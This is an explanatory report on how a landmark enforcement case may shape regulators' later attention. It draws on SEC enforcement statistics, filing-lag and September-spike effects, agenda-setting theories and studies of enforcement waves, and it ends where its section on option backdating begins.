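# How a Single Landmark Enforcement Case Shapes Regulatory Attention to New Technologies

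## Enforcement cases, regulatory attention and how each is measured

Regulatory enforcement is a public authority's use of legal powers against firms or people it believes have broken the rules it administers. The authority may be a securities regulator, a competition or data protection authority, or a medicines agency, and its powers range from warning letters to fines, lawsuits and product bans. When an authority is the first to act against a technology or practice, lawyers and journalists often say that the case will influence what regulators investigate for years.

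When an agency brings one case and then several more, the first case may have redirected the agency, or a scandal, a new law, a spread of misconduct or a change of leadership may have produced them all. The record of cases would look the same either way. Researchers have tests to distinguish these explanations, but the tests require a consistent way to date and classify cases. They also require a measure of regulatory attention, the share of an agency's limited capacity (staff, investigations, cases, guidance) that goes to one subject. Both are harder to obtain than they appear from the yearly press releases.

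### The life of a case

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, is a convenient example because it publishes yearly figures on its enforcement work. These figures cover fiscal years, which run from 1 October to 30 September, rather than calendar years.

A case starts with a complaint, a whistleblower, a referral from another agency, a newspaper story, or a company's own admission that its accounts were wrong. The SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2025, according to its results as reprinted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Staff who find one worth pursuing open a "matter under inquiry". At this informal stage they can ask for documents and interviews but cannot compel anyone to provide them. They need a formal order of investigation to issue subpoenas.

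In fiscal 2025, the SEC closed 1,095 matters without action, more than three for each of the 303 standalone actions it filed. Standalone actions are cases that do not derive from an earlier judgment. The fiscal 2025 results were the first in which the SEC disclosed how many matters it had closed without action, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026).

If the staff want to bring charges, they normally send a Wells notice, which sets out the charges they mean to recommend and gives the target a chance to respond. The SEC recently standardised this step in its Enforcement Manual, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The commissioners then vote on the charges, which can be filed in federal court or in the SEC's own administrative forum. Most defendants have agreed to settle by the time charges are filed. Monetary sanctions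 consist of disgorgement, which takes back the gains from the violation, and additional civil penalties. The SEC may also seek to bar individuals from the industry.

A settlement does not always end a case. *Measuring the Impact of SEC Enforcement Decisions* (Choi 2020) gives the example of Citigroup, which the SEC charged in October 2011 over misleading disclosures about a package of mortgage-linked debt. Citigroup agreed to pay $285 million without admitting or denying the allegations. A month later the judge, Jed Rakoff, refused to approve the deal, and an appeals court overruled him only in 2014. A study of what regulators did after the Citigroup case therefore has to choose which of these dates to count from.

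In SEC statistics, a "follow-on" proceeding seeks to bar or suspend someone based on an existing conviction or court order. In the debate about agenda-setting, a follow-on case is a later action against the same practice, by the same authority or another. The SEC's figure for follow-on proceedings therefore does not measure follow-on cases in the second sense.

### Why agencies have to choose

No agency can pursue every violation, and the law mostly leaves the choice to the agency. In the United States the leading case is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), which Nielson's *How Agencies Choose Whether to Enforce the Law* (2018) takes as a starting point. Death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs that states used in executions, and the agency declined. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review such refusals. An agency has to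 weigh whether its resources would do more good elsewhere, whether it is likely to win, whether the action fits its policies, and whether it has enough resources to act at all. Nielson's surveys and interviews at a handful of federal agencies suggest that very few decisions not to enforce reach a court.

European competition authorities vary more in how freely they can choose cases. *Priority Setting as the Blind Spot of Administrative Law Enforcement* (Brook and Cseres, 2024) maps how the authorities of the 27 EU member states, the United Kingdom and the European Commission chose theirs as of December 2020. Some followed the "opportunity principle" and could choose freely. The opposite "legality principle" requires an authority to look into every potential infringement it learns of. Authorities in Hungary, Croatia and the Czech Republic fell between the two and could drop a case only where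 the public interest allowed it. The authority in Cyprus could give a complaint lower priority but could not reject it.

Workload also limits how far one case can shift a regulator's attention. The European Commission used to examine every agreement that firms notified to it, and at the end of 1986 it had 3,522 competition cases pending. An authority that spends its time on incoming notifications has little capacity left to redirect, however famous the case.

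When an agency is free to choose what to examine, its choices form its supervisory priorities, the subjects it examines first, as shown by its published plans or its use of resources. Brook and Cseres recommend a balanced portfolio that combines ordinary infringements with landmark cases, which set a precedent and have a larger multiplier effect. This advice is sensible, but it makes cause and effect harder to study. If an agency picks its first case as the start of a planned series, the later cases result from that plan rather than from the first case.

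### First cases and famous cases

A first-of-kind action is the first formal use of a legal power against a given technology or practice, even if it is later dismissed or forgotten. A landmark case is a first-of-kind action that later regulators, courts or firms treat as a reference point. A careful observer can identify a first-of-kind action on the day it is filed, but can't be sure it is a landmark until others have started to cite it.

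The difference matters for research. Suppose regulators bring 100 first-of-kind actions against 100 new practices, and these actions have no influence on what regulators do next. Ten of the practices spread through their industries, and each draws 20 later cases because there are more violations to find. The other 90 fade, and each draws one. Lawyers remember the first cases against the ten practices that spread, so a scholar studying "landmark enforcement cases" picks those ten and wrongly concludes that a landmark leads to 20 more cases on average.

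Across all 100 actions, the average is 2.9 later cases, and the true effect is zero by construction. The scholar counted correctly, but the later cases created the fame, so selecting by fame meant selecting by outcome. Listing first-of-kind actions by date, including forgotten ones, before looking at what followed fixes this part of the problem. That lowers the scholar's estimate from 20 to 2.9. Lowering it to zero also requires estimating how many cases each practice would have drawn anyway.

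### Measures of attention

Most studies count cases because cases are public and dated, but a count gives every case the same weight. Choi compares two SEC cases that would count equally. In September 2016 the SEC charged the oil-services company Weatherford with inflating its earnings by more than $900 million, and Weatherford paid a $140 million penalty. In July 2018 the SEC charged the broker BGC Financial with deleting recordings of phone calls the agency had requested and with keeping poor expense records. The penalty was $1.25 million, and the parent company's share price did not move that day.

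Totals can also point in different directions in the same years, as the SEC's last three sets of results do:

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement actions | 583 | 456 | 348 |
| Monetary relief ordered | $8.2 billion | $17.9 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Money returned to investors | $345 million | $262 million | $731 million |

The number of enforcement actions fell by 40% in two years. The amount of money ordered peaked in 2025, though Cooley traces $14.9 billion of that record to a single judgment in the long-running litigation over Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme. The amount returned to investors was by far the highest of the three years in 2026. The trend also depends on which defendants are counted. Randall (2026), in *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*, reports that actions against public companies fell by 71% in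 fiscal 2026, while total actions fell by 24%.

The SEC's enforcement counts for fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026 may not cover the same categories of action. Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen, three lawyers at Sidley Austin, divide the 456 actions of fiscal 2025 into 303 standalone cases, 69 follow-on proceedings and 84 actions against companies that filed late. For fiscal 2026, the SEC (2026) reports 235 standalone and 113 follow-on actions, which add up to 348, and does not list actions against late filers separately.

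Measuring attention as a share of the caseload corrects for an agency's growth or shrinkage, but a topic's share can rise without any additional cases if other enforcement declines. The consultancy Brattle, which keeps an independent tally, put insider trading at 12.3% of SEC actions in fiscal 2026, the highest share since its series began in fiscal 2018, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Actions Drop to Estimated 308 in Fiscal 2026* (2026). On Brattle's total of 308 actions, that is about 38 cases. The preceding eight years averaged 710 actions, of which 38 cases would have been about 5%.

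Neither measure accounts for how much misconduct there is to find. Choi partly corrects for this by dividing SEC actions against public companies by the number of private securities class actions, reasoning that lawyers working for profit will sue more often when there is more fraud. The ratio fell from 0.53 in 2016 to 0.25 in 2017, so the drop in SEC cases that year probably did not come from a drop in fraud. Choi identifies four other possible explanations: the disruption of a change in leadership, an unusually busy 2016, a Supreme Court ruling that limited how far back the SEC could reach for disgorgement, and a shift of priorities towards small investors. The ratio rebounded in 2018, which fits some of these explanations better than others but does not show which is right.

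New units and staff are a better sign of regulatory attention than a press release because they take more resources, but a unit's name is a poor guide to how it will use its powers. In February 2025 the SEC launched a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit, whose remit includes blockchain and AI. That same month the SEC began dismissing crypto cases brought under its previous leadership, and it had dismissed seven by the end of May. A researcher who counted the new unit as increased attention to crypto-assets would have missed the agency's move away from crypto enforcement.

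Published priorities would be the most direct evidence of regulatory attention if all agencies published them. Only 48% of the competition authorities that Brook and Cseres surveyed adopted an agenda, and the Greek authority does not publish its own. Secrecy can be justified, because firms that know they are targets have time to hide evidence. The European Commission's guidance on its "enforcement priorities" for dominant firms has a misleading title, because it lays down criteria for applying the law and, in Brook and Cseres's reading, sets no priorities. A lack of guidance does not necessarily show a lack of attention either, because some agencies make rules for an industry through individual cases instead of published regulations, which critics call regulation by enforcement.

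Speeches take regulators the least effort and are the earliest sign of their attention. In July 2017 the SEC's new chairman, Jay Clayton, promised to focus on ordinary "main street" investors. Enforcement actions against public companies were low that year but recovered the next, so the speech was a guide to enforcement for a few months at most.

All these measures leave out work that never leads to a formal case. Brook and Cseres cite an estimate that inaction and informal action, such as a warning or a negotiated change of conduct, make up about 90% of what independent agencies do. By that estimate, relying on formal cases means measuring about a tenth of agency activity and assuming that the rest changes with it. Staff hours by subject would come closest to the definition of attention, but the SEC's fiscal 2025 results do not report them.

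### The filing lag and the September surge

Even a good count of cases reflects decisions an agency made some time ago. In fiscal 2018 the SEC took an average of 25 months from opening a matter to filing an action, against a target of 20, and filed 49% of its first actions within two years, against a target of 65%. These figures come from the agency's Inspector General, as reported in ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Failing in RIA Enforcement Duties* (2019). The Inspector General later found some improvement (Report No. 576). Individual cases can take far longer. Weatherford disclosed its accounting errors in March 2011, and its shares fell 10.1% that day, but the SEC did not file until more than five years later.

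If the SEC filed a first-of-kind action in January 2020 that prompted staff to open ten similar matters within weeks, the agency would file those cases around March 2022 at its average pace. Most of its filings in 2020 and 2021 would come from matters opened in 2018 and 2019, before the first case. Comparing the year before the action with the year after would therefore credit the first case with work already under way and miss the work it caused.

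A second distortion comes from the SEC's fiscal year, which ends in September. *The SEC's September Spike* (Donelson, Kubic and Toynbee, 2024) examines more than 13,000 SEC enforcement actions and finds that the agency files more of them in September than in any other month. An earlier draft, summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The SEC's September Enforcement Spike* (2022), covered fiscal years 2000 to 2020 and put September's share at 17.0%, about double that of an average month. Part of the surge comes from cases brought forward from the new fiscal year, but staff also turn to simpler cases and settle on easier terms. Of the cases filed in September, 71.3% were already settled when filed, against 65.7% in other months, and a smaller share alleged fraud under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule.

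From 2005 to 2018, the SEC brought an average of 9.6 actions against public companies and their subsidiaries in September and 2.8 in October. Kubic and Toynbee suggest in Texas McCombs' *Securities Watchdogs Bark More, Bite Less* that enforcement rises in September because the agency reports to Congress on the fiscal year that is ending and justifies its budget request for the next. Choi, who found the same pattern among public companies, cautions that the SEC may have scheduled its decision meetings in September for unrelated reasons.

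A first case announced in July will therefore seem to have set off a burst of activity by the autumn, and one announced in the last week of September will seem to have caused a lull. Later cases may also look milder than the first only because of the month in which they were announced. An enforcement wave is a cluster of actions in one industry denser than chance timing would produce, so anyone who thinks they have found one has to rule out calendar effects first.

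Comparing whole fiscal years removes most of the problem in ordinary years, but recent years have been unusual. The law firm Foley notes that the SEC filed more than half of its fiscal 2025 actions before the presidential inauguration on 20 January 2025, a rush that the new leadership has since criticised. Fiscal 2026 began with a government shutdown that lasted until 12 November 2025. By Brattle's count, the SEC filed 93 actions in the first half of that fiscal year and 215 in the second, including 99 in September.

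## Theories of why one case would redirect a regulator

A cluster of cases that remains after checking for calendar effects needs an explanation. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have proposed several ways one case could lead to others, though most were writing about other subjects, such as antitrust budgets, toxic waste or oil spills. The theories involve different steps between the first case and the next, so they also differ in when they predict later cases will come and which authorities will bring them.

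### How a win changes the next decision

*The Behavior of Administrative Agencies* (Posner, 1972) treats an agency as trying to get the most from a fixed budget. The agency values a possible case at the public benefit of winning it, multiplied by the chance of winning. A win also has value as a precedent, because it makes the next similar case easier to win and may deter other firms from doing the same thing.

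A simple model shows how a precedent could redirect an agency. Let p be the chance of winning, b the benefit of a win and c the cost of the case. The agency opens a case when p × b − c is greater than the value of the best other use of its staff, which is 2. Before any precedent, p is 0.4, b is 10 and c is 3, so the case is worth 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 1 and the agency doesn't open it. Then a court accepts the same legal argument in a similar case. The chance of winning rises to 0.7, and the cost falls to 2 because staff can reuse the complaint and the list of documents to request. The case is now worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5, so the agency opens it, although there is no more misconduct than before. Most of the increase comes from the better odds, which alone would make the case worth 4. The lower cost alone would make it worth 2, no better than the alternative.

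The agency in this example would also have passed on the first case if it had considered that case alone. It probably brought the case because it was looking ahead to later ones. If a win makes each later case worth 5, the agency gains 3 over its alternative, and a 0.4 chance of winning makes that an expected gain of 1.2 per later case. A single later case raises the value of the first from 1 to 2.2, enough to make it worth bringing. An agency that reasons this way plans its follow-on cases before it files the first, so the first case is more a step in the plan than its cause. Posner's agency also prefers to set precedents in cases where the defendant has little money at stake, since such a defendant has little reason to fight. First cases are therefore likely to be easier to win than randomly chosen ones.

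Posner's own model also includes the defendant's spending. The chance of winning is e × c / (c + c′), where c is the agency's spending on the case, c′ is the defendant's, and e measures how effective the agency's spending is. Settled law raises e. In Posner's worked example, the agency has $50 to spend on 20 small cases, each worth $10 to the public, and five large ones, each worth $40. Each group is worth $200 in total. The agency's spending is more effective in the small cases, where e is 2, than in the large ones, where e is 1.5, so the agency spends $33.20 on the small cases and $16.80 on the large ones.

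If a landmark win raised e in the large cases from 1.5 to 2, Posner's formulas would increase those cases' share of the budget from 34% to 47%. But Posner also observed that a further win adds little precedent once the law is settled. If the benefit of each large case fell from $40 to $30 at the same time, the two changes would cancel and the agency would divide its budget as before. A clear legal victory may therefore not shift an agency's attention if the agency wanted the cases mainly for the rule they would establish.

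Posner tested the model on the US Federal Trade Commission, which handles both antitrust and consumer protection. The Commission spent more than five times as much on the average antitrust case as on the average case about mislabelled textiles or furs, yet it spent a surprisingly large total on textiles and furs, where violations were easy to prove. Of 509 contested cases from selected years between 1938 and 1965, 20% were dismissed, compared with 44% of the antitrust cases. Posner did not consider results from one agency conclusive. They are decent evidence that an agency chooses cases based on its chances of winning and their cost, as the precedent theory assumes, but they do not show an agency changing course after a precedent.

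The same reasoning implies that any wave of cases has a limit, because an agency takes the easiest cases first and its odds of winning fall as it brings more. If p in the small example started at 0.7 and dropped by 0.05 with each new case, the agency would stop after six cases, because the seventh would be worth only 2. Successful cases may also reduce violations if punishing one firm deters others, an effect called general deterrence.

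A lost case should lower attention through the same mechanism. If a defeat cut p from 0.4 to 0.2, the next case would be worth 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1. But the agency in the example was already declining such cases, so its caseload would not change. The drop would be visible only in a field where the agency was already active. Posner also argued that Congress would cut the budget of an agency that lost every case, which gives staff another reason to retreat after a defeat. But he conceded that a case may occasionally have value even if the agency loses it. A defeat could, for example, show legislators a gap in the law.

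### Publicity and alarm

Enforcement cases also make news. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein 1999) explains how news about a danger can reinforce itself. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. After a striking event, some people voice alarm. Others, who know little about the matter, take that alarm as evidence and repeat it (an informational cascade). Some people have doubts but join in to avoid looking callous or stupid (a reputational cascade). Every statement makes the danger easier to recall, which brings in more people. Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an availability cascade.

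Officials respond to the same pressures. One who privately thinks a chemical spill harmless may still express concern in case the public later decides it was dangerous, which Kuran and Sunstein call reputational insurance. Opening an investigation gives the same protection but takes more work. After a first case makes headlines, staff who open similar matters will not have to explain later why they ignored the warning. Legislators may hold hearings at which campaigners testify, and any new law gives the campaigners more chances to raise the alarm. Kuran and Sunstein call people who set out to start such a process availability entrepreneurs, and they expect to find some in government. An agency that announces its first case against a new technology at a crowded press conference is acting as one.

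The attention a danger receives can be out of proportion to its size. Kuran and Sunstein contrast industrial waste dumps, which filled the news, with deer, which drew little coverage although collisions with them killed 100 people in the United States in 1996. As alarm grows in a cascade, people with doubts stop voicing them, and an agency hears less from anyone who thinks its staff should be working on something else.

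That silence may be fragile. Kuran and Sunstein cite an experiment in which the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after planted participants had agreed on a wrong answer. A third of the subjects gave wrong answers. When one planted participant disagreed with the others, the figure fell below 1%. If regulators behave at all like Asch's subjects, a published dissent by a single commissioner could do much to stop a reputational cascade.

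The theory explains past episodes better than it forecasts new ones. Kuran and Sunstein concede that small accidents can make a huge difference to the outcome and that observers cannot always identify them, even afterwards. Their main examples include Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside a chemical dump, and the scare over Alar, a chemical used on apples. The alarm spread in both episodes, so they do not show how often a first headline fails to cause wider alarm. Both alarms were also about hazards, so these examples do not show whether an enforcement case can start a cascade without a scandal behind it.

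### Reputation with several audiences

Carpenter and Krause (2012), in *Reputation and Public Administration*, define an agency's reputation as a set of beliefs that a network of audiences holds about its capacities, intentions, history and mission. A regulator's audiences include legislators, courts, the press and the firms it oversees. Researchers in this tradition explain an agency's actions by looking at who is watching it and what threatens its standing with them.

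A first case can change what these audiences expect. An agency that has never acted on a practice can say it is someone else's responsibility. Once the agency has brought a case, it has publicly claimed the subject, and the next similar scandal will look like its own failure. On this account, the agency brings follow-on cases to protect that claim.

The best available measurement comes from *The Effect of Salient Reputational Threats on the Pace of FDA Enforcement* (Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2013), which timed how long two enforcement divisions at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to decide on warning letters. Nearly all the criticism of these divisions accused them of doing too little. They moved faster when press coverage of the FDA's consumer protection work was more critical and slower when it was more favourable, but only in periods of fairly intense coverage. If the same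 pattern applies to which subjects an agency chooses, a first case that wins praise could lower attention rather than raise it, because it removes the pressure that produced that attention. The study measured speed, however, and an agency could slow down on every subject without changing how it divides its attention among them.

Agencies also differ in which pressures they respond to. Gilad (2015), in *Political pressures, organizational identity, and attention to tasks*, compared the British Financial Services Authority with Israel's Supervisor of Banks before the financial crisis. Both faced similarly strong demands to spend more effort on firms' alleged mistreatment of customers. Their distinct identities shaped their responses, which affected how much attention they paid to firms' capital and liquidity. The same famous case could therefore redirect one regulator but not another. The comparison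 also shows why extra attention to one subject should be weighed against reduced attention to others.

### Long stability, sudden change

Most subjects stay at the same place on the agenda for years. In 1993, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained this with the idea of a policy monopoly. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes a policy monopoly as a stable arrangement that controls both the definition of an issue and access to the institutions that deal with it. A small circle of specialists makes small adjustments, and outsiders have no access. When attention spreads, newcomers define the problem differently and other institutions take an interest. Each change brings further attention, so a minor shift in circumstances can produce a large shift in policy. Political scientists call this pattern punctuated equilibrium.

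An enforcement case could break one regulator's monopoly over an issue by changing how people understand a practice. If banking supervisors have long treated a product as a matter of design, and a securities regulator then charges its seller with fraud, consumer agencies, state prosecutors and legislators also have grounds to act. The theory implies a burst of activity by several authorities, much larger than the first case would seem to justify. It is little help in predicting which case will do this, because many cases of similar size leave the monopoly intact.

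John Kingdon's theory of policy windows, published in 1984, also addresses sudden change. Kingdon interviewed people in American health and transport policy and found three more or less separate processes: people notice problems, specialists work out proposals, and the political mood changes. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the policy window as an often brief chance to join the three. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, add that attention can jump suddenly, but policy changes dramatically only if policymakers are both willing and able to solve the problem. For a regulator, being able means having the legal power and the staff, so a case that attracts wide attention may change nothing at an agency that has neither.

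Policy windows often open after a focusing event, which is a sudden, visible, harmful event that pushes a subject onto the agenda. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examines natural disasters and industrial accidents and finds that most focusing events change which issues dominate their policy field. Interest groups then often try to expand or contain the issue.

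A landmark enforcement case does not fit the definition of a focusing event. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) describes a potential focusing event as rare, harmful, confined to a particular community, and known to officials and the public at the same moment. The main actors also cannot control it or plan it to gain an advantage. An agency plans an enforcement case and chooses the day it is announced. The fraud, breach or death behind the case may well be a focusing event, but then the event explains whatever follows.

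A landmark case is closer to another item on Kingdon's original list, the symbol that suddenly catches on. His example was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of American medicine. Kingdon thought such a symbol reinforces something already under way rather than being its main cause. If that is also true of cases, a landmark case comes to stand for a shift in attention that had already begun.

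Birkland looked for the effects of an event in the two years after it, while accepting that some fade quickly and others last much longer. No event guarantees a change in policy, and researchers can tell how "focal" an event was, or whether a case was a "landmark", only from what happened later.

### When cases trigger cases

Any of these mechanisms could repeat, with the second case helping to produce a third. If each case triggers m others on average, the first leads to m cases, those lead to m² more, and so on. For m below 1, the total including the first case is 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m), which gives 2 cases when m is 0.5 and 10 when m is 0.9. At m = 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and the process would continue until the agency ran out of money or violations to pursue.

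When m is close to 1, a small error in it greatly changes the result. An analyst who puts m at 0.95 instead of 0.9 doubles the expected total from 10 to 20. The formula also gives only an average, which few first cases will match. If the number of cases each one triggers varies at random around m (a Poisson distribution), about 41% of first cases would trigger no others when m is 0.9, and about 61% when m is 0.5. Triggering can therefore be strong even if many first cases are forgotten.

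The timing of the cases is more revealing than their total. If a case can trigger others only once it is public, and each new case takes 25 months to file (the SEC's average in fiscal 2018), then even with m at 0.9, only about 2.7 of the expected ten cases would have appeared after six years. If ten cases follow the first within three years, the pattern looks more like an agency that opened many matters at once than a chain of this kind. A chain would move faster if agencies filed more quickly or copied investigations they heard of before those became public.

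Triggering can also cross borders. Dorn, in *Regulatory herding versus democratic diversity*, argues that financial regulators "crowd" and "herd" much as the markets they supervise do, within Europe and across the Atlantic. Herding would make m higher for the group of authorities than for any one of them. It would also make the group's cases poor evidence of how much misconduct there is, since each authority is partly reacting to the others.

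### Explanations without a triggering case

The later cases might have come anyway. A scandal, a new law or the spread of misconduct can cause both the first case and the ones that follow. For example, after a newspaper exposes a fraud, an agency might open ten similar investigations in the same month, then file the simplest case after 12 months and the most complex after 40. To an outsider, the first case would seem to have led to the other nine, even though it was only the quickest to prepare. The American scandal over backdated stock options, which researchers have used to study what regulators investigate, raises this possibility.

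The spread of a technology works in the same way but more slowly. An agency usually acts once a practice has grown enough to produce complaints, and the practice keeps growing after the agency files. If the number of users doubles every year, violations will probably increase too, and later cases would follow even if nobody had heard of the first.

Leaders can produce a cluster of cases by ordering it. King & Spalding's *Drug Ad Crackdown Demonstrates Aggressive Stance* recounts that on 9 September 2025 the FDA sent thousands of drug companies a standard letter about their advertising, along with over 100 cease-and-desist letters about particular products. A presidential memorandum had directed the agency to act. Because the cease-and-desist letters went out on the same day, one case had no time to influence the next.

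A change of leadership explains less about work that depends on staff initiative, because a new leader inherits the existing staff. In *The Liberal Tilt of Financial Regulators*, Chen, Kalmenovitz and Sosyura (2026) examined 4,500 SEC employees and found that Democrats outnumber Republicans four to one, a tilt that persists across administrations. Commissioners can still stop work quickly, as they did when the SEC dismissed crypto cases in early 2025. A new leader should therefore affect which cases an agency files or drops sooner than what its staff look for.

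Chance can also produce what looks like a wave of enforcement. Suppose an agency brings an average of two cases a year in each of 40 industries, at random times. The probability of five or more cases in a given industry in a given year is about 5%. In a typical year, about two industries would have at least five cases, and an observer could mistake the first case in each for the cause of the others.

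### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can operate together, and some leave very similar records. Their predictions differ most on the following points.

| Explanation | When later cases begin | Which authorities act | How long it lasts | If the first case is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent and template | Staff open matters after the first case succeeds | Those that apply the same or similar law | Until the easy cases run out | Attention falls |
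| Publicity | Within weeks of the headlines | Any authority the public might blame | Months, or longer if a new law follows | Little change if the alarm has already spread |
| Reputation | After critics accuse the agency of neglect | The agency under criticism | As long as coverage is intense and critical | Depends on whether critics see weakness or overreach |
| Broken policy monopoly or open window | Suddenly, soon after attention spreads | Newcomers as well as the usual authority | The window is brief, but new rules and units stay | May rise if legislators fill a gap |
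| Common cause | Staff open many matters before the first case is public | Every authority exposed to the same scandal, law or misconduct | As long as the cause does | No change |
| New leadership | At the appointment or the instruction | One agency or government, often on several subjects | Until priorities or leaders change | Little change |
| Chance | No pattern | No pattern | The next period returns to the average | No change |

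The dates on which staff opened the later matters would be the most useful evidence. A matter opened before the first case became public cannot have resulted from the publicity, and one opened before the first case succeeded cannot have resulted from the precedent. The test is imperfect because staff know about their own agency's case long before outsiders do and may copy it early. Filing dates are much easier to find, but for about two years after the first case they don't show whether a matter was opened before or after it.

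How the first case ends also helps to separate the explanations. Most defendants settle before a court can rule on the legal argument, but a settlement still gives staff a template and makes headlines. If settled first cases lead to as many follow-on cases as litigated wins do, legal precedent in the strict sense probably matters little, and easier preparation or publicity probably explains the later cases. Cases abroad offer a similar check, since an American ruling does not bind a European authority. When American and European regulators act within a few months of each other, a shared scandal or imitation is a better explanation than legal precedent.

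An agency's response to losing its first case is the best of these tests for telling the theories apart. If precedent drives attention, the agency should turn elsewhere after a defeat, but if it is responding to a continuing scandal, it should look for a better case. However, agencies tend to lose where the evidence was thin or the practice was less harmful than it seemed, and attention to those fields might have declined anyway. American federal courts usually assign cases to judges at random, so a researcher could compare first cases that drew a sympathetic judge with those that drew a hostile one. The difficulty would be finding enough first cases that reached a ruling.

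## Statistical studies of what regulators investigate after a scandal

Too few first cases reach a ruling for most statistical work, so researchers have studied larger samples and other events. Some have tested whether enforcement actions cluster more than chance would predict. Others have measured what an agency did after a newspaper exposed a fraud, after its own staff embarrassed it, after a terrorist attack pulled investigators away, or after a new chairman took over. Most of these events could cause both a first case and the enforcement that follows it, so the studies are better evidence about the rival explanations than about the effect of a first case.

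### How often a case opens a wave

In *Enforcement Waves and Spillovers*, Choi, Karpoff and colleagues (2023) collected all 1,286 actions that the SEC or the US Department of Justice (DOJ) brought between 1978 and 2015 under the rules requiring companies to keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls. They sorted the firms into 48 industries and dated each action by the day the public first learned of the misconduct, which could be years before anyone filed charges.

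The study identified waves by comparing the actual timing of actions with random timing. For each industry, it distributed the actions at random across the 38 years, counted how many fell in each 24-month period, and repeated this 1,000 times. The 95th percentile of the simulated counts became the industry's threshold. A wave begins when an actual 24-month period contains at least that many actions, and it continues month by month until the count drops below the threshold.

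The microchip industry had 72 actions, an average of 3.8 in every 24 months. Random timing produces clumps, so the method set the threshold for a wave higher, at 11. The actual record has 24 actions in the 42 months from August 2004 to January 2008, which the method treats as a single wave.

The method found 27 waves in 21 industries. The study reports that these waves contain a quarter of all actions, but its tables place 387 of the 1,286 actions, or 30%, inside waves. The median wave lasted 29 months. The longest, in business services, lasted 85 months and included 91 actions, almost a quarter of all those in waves.

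In the 21 industries, 24-month periods inside a wave averaged 11.93 actions, compared with 1.76 outside. Part of that gap arises because the method selects the busiest periods as waves. If chance alone had put 11 of the 72 microchip actions into one 24-month period, the other 61 would average 3.4 per 24 months, so the industry would show about three times as many actions inside its "wave" as outside it. The threshold, which averages 8.4 actions across the 27 waves, is a fairer comparison. By that measure, the waves had about 40% more actions than the densest clump that chance would plausibly produce.

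Some of the 27 probably arose by chance. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, about one industry in 20, or two or three of the 48, should show a wave by chance, and probably more because a total equal to the threshold counts as a wave. The total number of actions equalled the threshold in five waves and exceeded it by one in eight others.

The simulation also assumes that an action is equally likely in any month from 1978 to 2015. But 15 of the 27 waves began between 2000 and 2006, the years of the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A general rise in accounting enforcement would produce apparent industry waves in many industries at once, even if no case led to another in the same industry.

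The paper does not report how often an action turns out to be the first in a wave, which would be useful for forecasting, but its tables allow a rough estimate. There were 27 actions that opened waves and 899 outside waves. Leaving out later actions in a wave, since they joined one already under way, 27 of 926 actions, or 2.9%, opened a wave. Dropping the 13 waves that barely met the threshold lowers the figure to about 1.4%. The median wave contained 11 actions, including the opener.

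This base rate of about 3% has a narrow scope:

- It covers accounting violations, an old offence. None of the openers need have been a first-of-kind action, and the rate for new technologies could be higher or lower. An agency that picks a first case as the start of a series would raise it, and practices that fade quickly would lower it.
- Regulators were the first to reveal the misconduct in only about 20% of actions. In the rest, the public learned of it from the company, a lawsuit or the press, so most openers are revelations that an agency later acted on.
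- The waves are by industry. A practice that spread thinly across many industries might never cross a threshold in any of them.
- An action outside a wave could still have had a few follow-on cases, so the other 97% did not all lead to nothing.

Investors seemed able to tell some cases that began a wave from isolated ones. When the public learned of misconduct early in a wave, shares of other companies in the industry fell by an average of 0.24% that day. Outside waves, the average fall was 0.014%, too small to distinguish from zero. Within waves, larger falls tended to be followed by more revelations in the industry over the next 24 months. Such small falls would be hard to use for forecasting, because in any single case they cannot be distinguished from ordinary daily movements in share prices.

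### What precedes a wave

To look for the origin of the waves, Choi, Karpoff and colleagues applied the same method to the dates when firms began breaking the rules. They found 25 clusters of violations, 18 of which were followed by a wave of enforcement in the same industry. Among actions whose violations fell in a cluster, 63% were part of a wave, compared with 17% of the others.

All of those violations come from cases the agencies went on to bring, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that the spread of misconduct is a common cause. If staff who had found one fraud in an industry searched it for similar frauds from the same years, they would create a cluster of known violations even if other industries were just as dishonest.

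The study therefore used a measure that does not depend on enforcement, the F-score, which estimates from a company's published accounts how likely it is to be misstating them. It covered listed companies generally, including those no agency ever charged. The link was weaker on this measure but still present. Of the actions in waves, 32% belonged to a cluster of suspicious accounts, compared with 13% of the actions outside waves. About two-thirds of the wave actions had no such warning sign, partly because of error in the formula and perhaps partly because enforcement effort does cluster.

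Waves also became more likely when the SEC's budget grew. The paper acknowledges that the direction of cause is unclear, since Congress may give the agency more money when it expects more cases. But a bigger budget could explain waves without any trigger, because an agency with spare staff can save money by investigating several firms in an industry it already understands.

The SEC's stated priorities, by contrast, seemed to matter little. The authors identified 38 priority areas in the agency's annual reports for 2011 to 2015. Ten of them involved accounting violations, and only nine of the 50 sample firms in those ten areas were in a wave. They conclude that investigators follow the evidence rather than a plan. The test is weaker than it sounds because only two of the 27 waves overlapped with those five years, which left little for the priorities to match. The finding also concerns accounting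 fraud, which investigators usually hear about from outside the agency. An agency has more freedom to plan when it looks into a practice that nobody has reported.

### The option backdating scandal

Evidence that investigations come in waves by industry doesn't show what started each wave. The stock option backdating scandal is more useful because the order of events is known.

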